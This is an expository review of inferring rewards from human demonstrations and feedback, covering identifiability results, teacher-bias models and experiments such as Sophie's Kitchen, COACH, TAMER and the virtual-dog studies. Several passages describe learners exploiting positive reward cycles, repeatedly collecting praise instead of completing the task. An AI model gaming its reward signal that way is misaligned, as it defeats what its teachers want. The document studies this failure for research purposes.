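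Even then, every reward function $R$ remains possible, because the planner could be one that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. The operator who releases the nut too high may want to release it there, may want to release it lower but misjudge the depth, or may want nothing in particular. Whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

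The natural reply is that the robot should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both, known as Kolmogorov complexity. They then exhibit three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The planner always outputs $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
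- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The three explanations are short because each can be built from the shortest explanation of all. Running that explanation's planner on its reward gives $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the three. Each is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest.

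Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and add an instruction to the true planner to reverse it back, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly longer. Under this explanation, the operator wants the nut off the peg but always plans in a way that puts it on.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people from different cultures, or even one person on two occasions, judge the rationality of the same behaviour differently. All of the results depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The argument about opposite goals doesn't need the conjecture, and it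 is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot identify the true explanation.

Some assumption about people therefore has to come from outside the behavioural data. An engineer can state the overall goal, such as that operators want the nut on the peg. The finer parts of the reward, such as how much force is too much, are harder to specify because a habit and a preference look alike there.

A good fit to the demonstrations doesn't show that the assumption was right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects the robotics problem to a similar one in economics, warns that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. The error may appear only when circumstances change, for example when the robot has to work at a higher table.

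### Learning the bias from several tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible, and they needed two. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks, so that demonstrations from many tasks all provide evidence about one planner. This alone doesn't rule out the perverse operator, who could be perverse in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the robot knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

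If the robot knows the rewards for some tasks, it first uses those tasks to train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's policy from the reward and the task layout. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for the reward that best explains the demonstrations in the remaining tasks. If it knows none of the rewards, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

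The tests used 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares and twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. One was optimal, five had a systematic bias, and the other six were the same demonstrators with random errors added. Each figure below is the reward that an optimal planner collects when it uses the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Simulated demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, no rewards known | Assume optimal, exact planner |
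|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Overconfident, no noise | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Gives in to nearby temptation, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one. Without the initial training on an optimal planner, the average fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent, so most of the performance depended on the assumption that people are nearly optimal. In the last column, an exact planning algorithm, which a neural network only approximates, recovered 97.5 per cent from the noise-free overconfident demonstrator although it ignored the overconfidence. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's approximation error outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But the exact planner failed badly when the demonstrator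 was noisy.

No humans took part, and real teachers fit both assumptions poorly. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks. A novice is not close to optimal, and an operator who is still practising doesn't plan the same way every day. But the version with known rewards suggests a practical check. Operators could first perform a task with a goal set by the engineer, such as releasing the nut at a marked height, and the robot could estimate their typical error from the result. The calibration task would have to resemble the real one closely.

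A bias can even be useful once the robot knows what it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different size lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the robot learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the robot learns which one is larger.

### What the teacher could have done instead

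The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over everything the teacher could have shown, which researchers call the choice set. Most methods include every trajectory the robot's joints allow. Many people can't produce most of these, particularly if they are using a joystick or have a physical disability.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) illustrates the resulting error with a person who wants a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright but cannot avoid spilling at least 75 per cent of it. Suppose the possible trajectories spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, $\beta = 5$, and the robot considers two rewards, the fraction spilled and its negative. The person demonstrates the 75 per cent trajectory. If the robot knows that the only alternative was to spill everything, the demonstration is 3.5 times as probable under the wish to keep the cup upright. If the robot assumes that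 all five trajectories were available, the demonstration is 12 times as probable under the wish to spill. Under that assumption, three such demonstrations raise the ratio to about 1,800 to 1, so more data makes the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it is safer for a robot to underestimate the choice set, the trajectories available to the teacher, than to overestimate it. They assume that the teacher always shows the best available trajectory. That trajectory is also the best in any smaller set that contains it, so a robot that leaves out some alternatives never rules out the true reward. In the worst case it learns nothing. A robot that includes impossible alternatives may find one that scores higher under the true reward than the trajectory shown. It may then reject the true reward and become certain of a wrong one.

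A robot might instead wait for the teacher to reveal the whole choice set. But people who are trying to show good behaviour rarely show bad behaviour. With rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that a particular zero-reward trajectory appears among $N$ demonstrations is at most

$$1 - \left[\frac{|\Xi| - 2 + e^{\beta}}{|\Xi| - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right]^N$$

where $|\Xi|$ is the number of trajectories in the choice set. For two trajectories, $\beta = 5$ and fifty demonstrations, this is 28.5 per cent. The simpler expression $1 - (1 - e^{-5})^{50}$ is a close approximation and gives 28.7 per cent. The robot would need about 103 demonstrations before the bound reached one half.

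Their algorithm therefore constructs the alternatives itself. It randomly deforms each demonstration and also looks for similar trajectories that would have required fewer joystick commands or fewer changes of command. The robot then infers a reward under which the real demonstration was better than these easier ones. Ten students tested the method by teaching a seven-joint arm three tasks with a two-axis joystick. Each task was designed so that nobody could demonstrate it properly. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than either one that assumed every trajectory was possible or one that considered only random deformations.

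The study was small, and its tasks guaranteed that the users' limitations were real. If a skilled operator deliberately tilts a cup to pour out half of it, a robot that treats every demonstration as the limit of a person's ability may wrongly infer that the operator wanted to spill less.

### Inferring how a person teaches

Teachers also differ in what they choose to point out. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to sort screws into short and long. The person points to one short screw, which may be chosen arbitrarily or may be the longest one that still counts as short.

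Suppose the screws are 1 to 10 cm long in whole centimetres, every cutoff is equally likely beforehand, and the person points to the 4 cm screw. If the person always indicates the longest short screw, the cutoff is 4 cm. If the person picks short screws at random, the cutoff could be anything from 4 to 10 cm, with an expected value of 6.4 cm. The robot can't tell from one example which strategy the person uses. If it began with even odds, it would now give a 48 per cent probability that the person always picks the longest short screw. If the person points to a 4 cm screw again in the next round, that probability rises to 84 per cent, because a person choosing at random would probably have picked a different length.

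This is joint inference. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of a goal $\theta$ and a teaching strategy $\phi$, and after each action it multiplies that probability by how likely the combination made the action. For demonstrations, Losey and O'Malley represent the strategy by a number between −1 and +1:

$$P(u \mid x, \theta, \phi) \propto \exp\bigl\{\alpha\,\bigl[Q(x,u,\theta) + \phi\,(R(x',\theta) - R(x,\theta))\bigr]\bigr\}$$

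Here $u$ is the action in state $x$, $x'$ is the state it leads to, and $R$ is the reward of a state. $Q$ is the total reward from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$. At $\phi = 0$ the teacher is Boltzmann-rational. A teacher with positive $\phi$ favours states with locally high reward, while one with negative $\phi$ moves towards bad states to draw attention to them. Suppose two moves have the same $Q$, but one leads to a square whose reward is one point higher than the current square's and the other leads to a square with the same reward as the current one. At $\alpha = 5$, the teacher chooses the higher-reward square 50 per cent of the time if $\phi = 0$, 99.3 per cent if $\phi = +1$, and 0.7 per cent if $\phi = -1$.

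Losey and O'Malley tested joint inference on 8-by-8 grids. Their "simulated user study" used 100 simulated teachers for each of nine combinations of reward complexity and teacher reliability, and had no human participants. In all nine combinations, the robot that inferred the strategy lost less reward than robots that assumed $\phi = -1$ or $\phi = +1$, and in eight it estimated the reward function more accurately. It kept its advantage when the teachers took some completely random actions.

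The simulations compared joint inference only with the two extremes. They left out $\phi = 0$, which most existing methods assume, so they don't show how much joint inference would improve on ordinary practice. The result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's because a single number between −1 and +1 describes very few of the possible planners. Joint inference works when the true strategy is among the candidates or near them. Losey and O'Malley also hold each person's strategy constant. They suggest that a robot could discount older evidence if the strategy changes, but did not test this.

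### When a more detailed model does worse

People who know that a robot is learning may choose actions for what they teach it, and experiments show that people exaggerate their actions. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot should assume this. A literal person pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person tries to make the goal clear. Suppose a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass sees a person use the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses the pavement half the time, so a robot that assumes a literal person and starts from even odds puts the probability of a ban at two thirds. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes a pedagogic person becomes certain of a ban.

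Write L for literal and P for pedagogic, and let $U_{PL}$ be the payoff that a pedagogic person shares with a robot that assumes a literal one. The first letter always refers to the person and the second to the robot's assumption. Milli and Dragan prove that

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The two outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would. So treating a literal person as pedagogic is never better than the opposite mistake.

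They then used demonstrations from 60 people in a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. In half of the design, participants were told that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. Even with these participants, the literal robot identified the dangerous colours at least as often as the pedagogic one, the reverse of the predicted ranking, although the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that people varied, and the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 per cent of those asked to teach. In simulation, however, this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90 per cent, still above the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

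A model that predicts people better does not necessarily fix the problem. Milli and Dragan tried a blend of the two models, which fitted the demonstrations far better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. This result is a reason for caution about the simulations of joint inference, in which the simulated teachers really used every modelled strategy.

A small example shows how prediction and inference can come apart. Suppose there are two equally likely goals and three possible actions. The first goal leads to action 1 twice and action 2 once, and the second goal leads to action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Two models agree that the first goal produces actions 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. For the second goal, model A gives actions 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and model B reverses them. Model A makes the nine observed actions four times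 as probable. But actions 1 and 3 identify the goal under both models, so only the three cases of action 2 matter for inference. Model A gives each goal even odds there and assigns the true goals a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125. Model B leans towards the second goal, which is right in two cases of three, and reaches 4/27, or 0.148. (Milli and Dragan print an extra factor of 2/3 in that last figure, which would reverse the comparison; their own probabilities give 4/27.)

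### How sensitive the inferred reward is

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of the teacher does not give a nearly correct reward. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any tolerance, they construct a teacher who differs from the model by less than the tolerance in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the teacher's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. A real person is unlikely to have such a narrow bias, for example towards a release height of 4.1873 cm but not 4.1874 cm.

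Hong and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward parameter increases, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and $D$ is the average divergence between the model's action probabilities and the teacher's in the states that the teacher visits. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the action probabilities depend on the reward. Halving $D$ halves the bound on the squared error, so the bound on the error itself falls by only about 29 per cent.

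Their experiments were consistent with the optimistic result. They simulated demonstrators who underestimated random slips, overvalued immediate rewards or misjudged the power of an engine, and in each case, when the divergence was small, so was the reward error. The same was true of a simulated demonstrator who had not finished learning a lunar landing game. They also recorded ten people playing the game. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of where they wanted to land improved as its model came closer to their behaviour.

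These tests were easier than teaching usually is. The reward had only one unknown parameter. The half-trained demonstrator stayed at one level of skill within each dataset, so the test is weak evidence about someone who improves while recording. The "human" policy was cloned from all ten players' pooled data, which removes the differences between them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, were more pessimistic. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for the error in the inferred reward to stay below a given threshold when the teacher is modelled as optimal, Boltzmann-rational or similar, and found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. This is consistent with the result from Hong and colleagues, which covers only smooth departures from a model, whereas Skalse and Abate considered all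 departures. An engineer who can't check the smoothness condition has no guarantee, and Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound where the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

More recent work also gets a positive result by restricting the bias. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that a slightly mistaken teacher acts in every environment as if pursuing one reward close to the true one. The reward that the robot learns then transfers to new environments about as well as the teacher's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This assumption fits an operator who has slightly misunderstood the task, but probably not one who misjudges depth from one camera angle and not from another, because no single reward close to the true one would explain the operator's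 behaviour from both angles.

With several teachers, there may be no single reward to find, even if each teacher is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), which studies ratings of responses rather than robots, shows that pooled preferences sometimes cannot be reproduced by any single score. Suppose three operators rank three ways of inserting the nut, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a Bradley–Terry model would need to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score, however many comparisons the operators supply.

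## Experiments on people who reward and punish a learning robot

Theorists must make assumptions about how teachers behave, and experiments can test them one at a time. Evaluative feedback suits such tests well because each response is a single number, and an experimenter can hold the robot's behavior fixed while varying what the teacher believes about it.

### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked whether people give rewards the way reinforcement learning assumes they do. Eighteen participants taught Sophie, a robot on a computer screen, to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick objects up, put them down and use one on another, and the task had about 10,000 states. Participants could teach only through rewards between −1 and +1, which they sent by dragging the mouse. They could click on an object to show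 that a reward was about it. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie then baked alone. All but one succeeded in teaching Sophie to bake the cake.

Sophie ran on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

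Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. The learning rate $\alpha = 0.3$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. The discount factor $\gamma = 0.75$ makes a reward one step later count for 75 per cent as much. The algorithm credited every reward to the latest action and ignored which object the participant had clicked.

Participants often meant something else. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a suggestion to use it next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used. Suppose all estimates are zero, Sophie has just put down the spoon for no reason, and a participant rewards the bowl with +1 to mean "pick this up". The estimate for putting down the spoon rises to 0.3, so Sophie will probably do it again.

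In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) call input about future actions "guidance" and use "feedback" only for input about past ones. A robot could have a separate channel for each, or it could learn from one channel that carries both, as Knox, Stone and Breazeal proposed in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*.

On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still behaving badly, so they were not simply responding to its improvement, as Thomaz and colleagues had first suspected. Several participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have given up on punishment because it produced no visible reaction. There is some evidence that encouragement was part of the cause. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*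 (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in later work, people used the reward channel less for encouragement when they had a separate button for it, and the learner performed better.

### Why feedback increases in some studies and tapers off in others

Thomaz and colleagues expected participants to get used to teaching and reward less often. Instead, the ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of training, until many participants were giving about one reward per action. The average over whole sessions was 0.77. (A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analyses cover only the 13 people who finished.)

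In interviews, participants said they had come to realise that their rewards were helping, even though Sophie didn't react at once. The delay occurs because a Q-learning agent explores fairly randomly and often shows what it has learned only when it starts again after a failure. Many participants tried object-specific rewards early on, then dropped them after correctly noticing that they had no special effect. Fatigue would have reduced both kinds of feedback, whereas a changed belief about the learner explains why one rose and the other fell, although the direct evidence for this belief is anecdotal.

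Other researchers have also seen feedback taper off. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites three earlier studies that found this, including *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues). One of the clearest measurements comes from *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), in which 41 people trained a virtual dog programmed to improve and then to perform perfectly for seven game days. Praise for correct steps fell by about 0.05 per day on a scale from −1 to +1, but was still about 0.43 on the day after the perfect run.

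These results conflict less than they seem to. Thomaz and colleagues counted how often people rewarded an agent that still had a lot to learn. Ho and colleagues required a response to every step and measured how strongly people praised a dog that had nothing left to learn. The same teacher could give rewards more often after discovering that they work, and praise less strongly once the learner has mastered the task.

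Each possible cause of tapering would produce a different pattern of feedback. A tired teacher gives less feedback whatever the robot does. A satisfied one will start again as soon as the robot makes a mistake, and one who has concluded that the presses don't work will stay silent even then. The cause matters to an engineer because silence means that the robot should carry on if the teacher is satisfied, but is uninformative if the teacher is tired. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that falling feedback alone can't identify the cause, so they looked for a change in the sign of the feedback instead.

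### The same step, praised and punished

Their participants, recruited online, taught a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples of all three. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (treats).

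Each dog walked the route three times. It behaved as described on the first two walks, but on the third every dog behaved like an "alright" one, so the first step of that walk was the same for everyone.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The bad condition differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue can't explain this, since all sessions were equally short. The participants were given a verbal label and also saw two walks, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of what they were told from the effect of what they saw. Either way, the feedback depended on the learner's policy as well as on the state and the action. So if a robot improves during training, early and late labels for the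 same step will differ even though the teacher's goal hasn't changed.

### The advantage function and COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is its average over the actions the policy would choose.

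Suppose a robot has three actions with values 0, 5 and 10, and these values don't depend on what it does later. If it nearly always takes the worst action, $V^\pi$ is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. If it nearly always takes the best, $V^\pi$ is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. For a robot that takes the best action with probability $p$ and otherwise the worst, the middle action's advantage is $5 - 10p$, which turns negative when $p$ passes one half. The best action's advantage is $10 - 10p$, which shrinks to zero as the robot learns to take it every time. The account therefore predicts that praise for the best action will taper off, as well as that feedback on the middle action will change sign.

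The account does not fit the dog experiment completely. An alright dog that takes its usual step has an advantage of zero, but participants gave that step −18.3, significantly below zero. Ho and colleagues measured praise after seven perfect days, which should also have been close to zero but was not. In both experiments, the account correctly predicts the direction in which feedback changes but not its level.

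Perhaps people compare an action partly with the learner's habit and partly with the best action available. With a weight of 70 per cent on habit, the middle action in the example gets +2 from a bad learner, −1.5 from an alright one and −5 from a good one. The signs are right, but the harshest feedback is predicted for the good condition, and the mean feedback there was actually milder than in the alright condition. Alternatively, participants may have been punishing the alright dog for ignoring two rounds of correction. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it compared responses to a single step.

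The learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback $f$ directly to change the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\,f$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, so praise moves the policy in that direction and punishment moves it in the opposite one. Dividing by the action's probability prevents frequent actions from gaining just because the teacher sees them more often. Silence counts as $f = 0$ and changes nothing. For example, a policy might choose between two actions with probability proportional to the exponential of each action's adjustable preference score. If the actions start out equally likely and $\alpha = 0.1$, feedback of +4 raises the chosen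 action's probability from 50 to about 60 per cent.

COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage, or the advantage plus any amount that is the same for every action in a state. The added amount cancels out on average because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so they can't all rise together. The mixture of habit and best action in the example has this form, so the mismatch in the dog experiment may do COACH little harm. The proof also covers a teacher who adds the same encouragement to every response. But the encouragement cancels out only over many presses, so in a short session it strengthens whatever the robot happens to do first.

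### When a robot collects praise

A simpler approach treats each press as reward and has the robot collect as much as it can. People's feedback is badly suited to this. Suppose the robot arm is holding a nut one step from the peg. The operator gives +1 for each move towards the peg, nothing for a move away, and +2 for placing the nut, which ends the attempt. The robot can place the nut for +2, or it can back off and return indefinitely, which is worth

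$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this comes to about 4.7, so the robot never places the nut. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The robot places the nut only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.78, or if the operator punishes retreat about as strongly as they praise progress. Cederborg and colleagues point out that this is a lot to expect of a teacher, who would have to ensure that the total reward depended only on where the robot ended up, not on how it got there.

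*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which 66.7 per cent of trainers created at least one such cycle while teaching a simulated robot to find its way through a grid. The robot did better the less weight it gave to future reward.

TAMER, Knox and Stone's algorithm, avoids the cycles by ignoring future reward. It trains a model to predict the feedback for each state and action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In the nut example, it compares +2 for placing the nut with nothing for backing off, and places it. TAMER assumes that a press is a judgement on the latest behaviour and that the teacher has already considered the consequences. It also assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback throughout training, which the virtual-dog experiment contradicts.

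This second assumption can cause a robot to unlearn a correct action. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 10 for staying still and 8 for moving forward. The robot correctly stays still, and the teacher gives a mild +1. The prediction for staying still falls towards 1, and once it drops below 8, the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a scenario to cause this failure and consistently produced it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. With COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the action more likely.

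They also trained the TurtleBot to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball or travelling back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. COACH learned each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three that didn't have to be built up from simpler behaviours. The only trainer was a co-author who knew how both algorithms worked and deliberately gave less praise over time. The trial showed that COACH could run on a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera images, but not how well a newcomer could train it.

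The result also depended partly on how COACH assigned credit. It applied each response to what the robot had done 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time, and with decreasing strength to the actions before that. For ordinary presses of +1 or −1, the effect on earlier actions halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special +4 press, it took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once, and TAMER had no equivalent.

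If the robot ignores future rewards, the teacher must approve every step instead of just identifying the goal. Knox and Stone partly solved this problem by returning the robot to the start each time it reached the goal and letting it count the rewards of the next attempt, so that reaching the goal no longer ended its rewards. A far-sighted robot then learned well, and there was some evidence that it could adapt when the grid changed. But the excess of praise again caused problems when the robot mainly updated its estimates for nearby states, as many algorithms for larger problems do.

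### Reward as communication

Teachers might still remove a cycle once they saw a robot exploiting it. Ho and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments based on two ideas of what feedback is for. Teachers may use it as reinforcement, giving the learner incentives to maximise, or as communication, signalling which actions are correct.

In the first experiment, 39 people rated each of the 24 possible moves of a virtual dog that had to follow a path into a house and stay out of the garden. Thirty-six of them created at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers counted a cycle that included punishments only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would find it worthwhile. One loop, in which the dog walked most of the way along the path and returned through the garden, earned an average of +1.20. Eighty more people repeated the task, half with a scale of physical rewards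 and punishments and half with a scale of praise and scolding. Cycles were created by 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

Later experiments in the series used dogs that learned from feedback, with 180 participants, six algorithms and ten game days of at most ten steps each. Two of the algorithms treated feedback as a signal, and four treated it as reward to maximise. People could teach all six to stay on the path. The dogs that treated feedback as a signal went on to enter the house, but the reward-maximising dogs tended to keep walking on the path and collecting praise. Their teachers did not reduce the praise, and gave slightly more of it to the two algorithms that planned ahead and could exploit it best.

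All six algorithms could learn the task, since a simulated teacher that rewarded only the final step into the house and punished wrong moves succeeded with each of them. Human teachers also had more trouble with the reward-maximising learners when these took no random actions and when they appeared as children instead of dogs. This is strong evidence against treating praise as something to maximise, at least when people have only about one hundred steps in which to adjust.

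However, people did not all send the same kind of signal. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as Ho and colleagues had expected. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. A robot that takes a reward to mean the action was correct would misread their feedback.

### What silence means

A learner that treats feedback as a signal has to decide how far to trust it. The policy-shaping algorithm that Cederborg and colleagues tested assumes that each judgement is right with probability $C$. If an action has received $\Delta$ more positive than negative judgements, the probability that it is good is

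$$\frac{C^\Delta}{C^\Delta + (1-C)^\Delta}$$

They set $C$ to 0.7, so one positive judgement gives a probability of 70 per cent and three give 93 per cent. The formula treats judgements as independent. Cederborg and colleagues note that this is only an approximation, because a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. If someone always repeats their first answer, the probability should stay at 70 per cent after three judgements.

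Twenty-six participants watched recordings of the video game Pac-Man and marked the character's moves as correct or bad. A learning agent then used these marks while playing 1,000 games. On the harder of two boards, it averaged 413 points with human feedback, 372 with feedback from a program based on one winning strategy, and 354 with no feedback. The program marked a move as bad whenever it departed from that strategy, even if the move was also a way to win. Human feedback that varied among acceptable strategies therefore helped the agent more than perfectly consistent feedback that accepted only one.

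The participants gave no response to about 30 per cent of the moves. The meaning of this silence depended on their instructions. When participants were told that the character would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, their feedback on the harder board led to an average of 371 points. When they were told that silence would mean it could have done better, the average was 410. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) addressed the same problem with algorithms that account for a trainer's strategy, including how that trainer uses silence.

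Selective silence may also explain some of the positive bias in Sophie's Kitchen, because participants could ignore a mistake and wait for something to praise. When Ho and colleagues required a response to all 24 possible moves, the average was −0.03, almost perfectly balanced. Mostly positive feedback doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher thinks most of the robot's actions are good.

### Thumbs or marks out of ten

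People's ratings of a robot change even when its behaviour stays the same. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The workers were not told that the second hundred clips were the same as the first hundred. Half the workers rated each clip as good or bad (binary feedback), and half gave it a number from 0 to 10 (scalar feedback).

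| Comparison of the two ratings of a clip | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Binary, same answer | 76.3% |
| Scalar, same number | 25.2% |
| Scalar, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| Scalar, within 2 points | 77.7% |

The two scales may not be equally reliable, even though the first and last rows are similar. Two random binary answers match half the time, while two random numbers from 0 to 10 fall within two points of each other about 40 per cent of the time. Real ratings cluster around favourite values, which raises both figures. Yu and colleagues also measured how well the ratings correlated with the quantities that TAMER, COACH and policy shaping are meant to estimate, and found no significant difference between the scales. Sessions took about 30 minutes with scalar ratings and 29 with binary ones.

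Much of the inconsistency came from people becoming more generous or harsher overall. Between the two halves, 74 of the 90 people shifted their average rating by more than 0.5 points on the scalar scale or 0.05 on the binary one (with good as 1 and bad as 0), and 48 of them shifted upwards. Chance would produce some of these shifts. Binary raters changed about 24% of their answers, and if each change were equally likely to go either way, about 30% of these raters would shift by more than 0.05, but 33 of the 45 (73%) did. The robot had not improved, so these people were applying a different standard to the same behaviour within half an hour.

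Raters also differed from one another: on average, a binary rater's answers differed significantly from those of 58 per cent of the other binary raters. Among scalar raters the average was 84 per cent, partly because a finer scale makes personal habits easier to detect. Someone who gives bad moves a 6 and good moves a 9 may agree completely with someone who gives them a 2 and a 7, but an algorithm that counts everything above 5 as praise will treat the first person as approving of every move.

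Yu and colleagues' correction method, STEADY, estimates where each person's boundary lies:

1. It splits the person's first 20 ratings at their average into a positive and a negative group.
2. It assigns each new rating to whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.
3. If the rating could plausibly belong to either group, it moves a borderline rating from one group to the other to reduce the overlap.
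4. It replaces the number by a positive or negative label, with more weight the more clearly the rating belongs to its group.

To test the method, they used TAMER to train a separate policy on each person's ratings and ran every policy ten times on the real robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14. Policies trained on corrected scalar ratings scored on average 4.2 points higher than those trained on binary ratings and 5.1 points higher than those trained on raw scalar ratings. The comparison with raw scalar ratings is the better test of the correction because both sets of ratings came from the same people, whereas the binary ratings came from different people.

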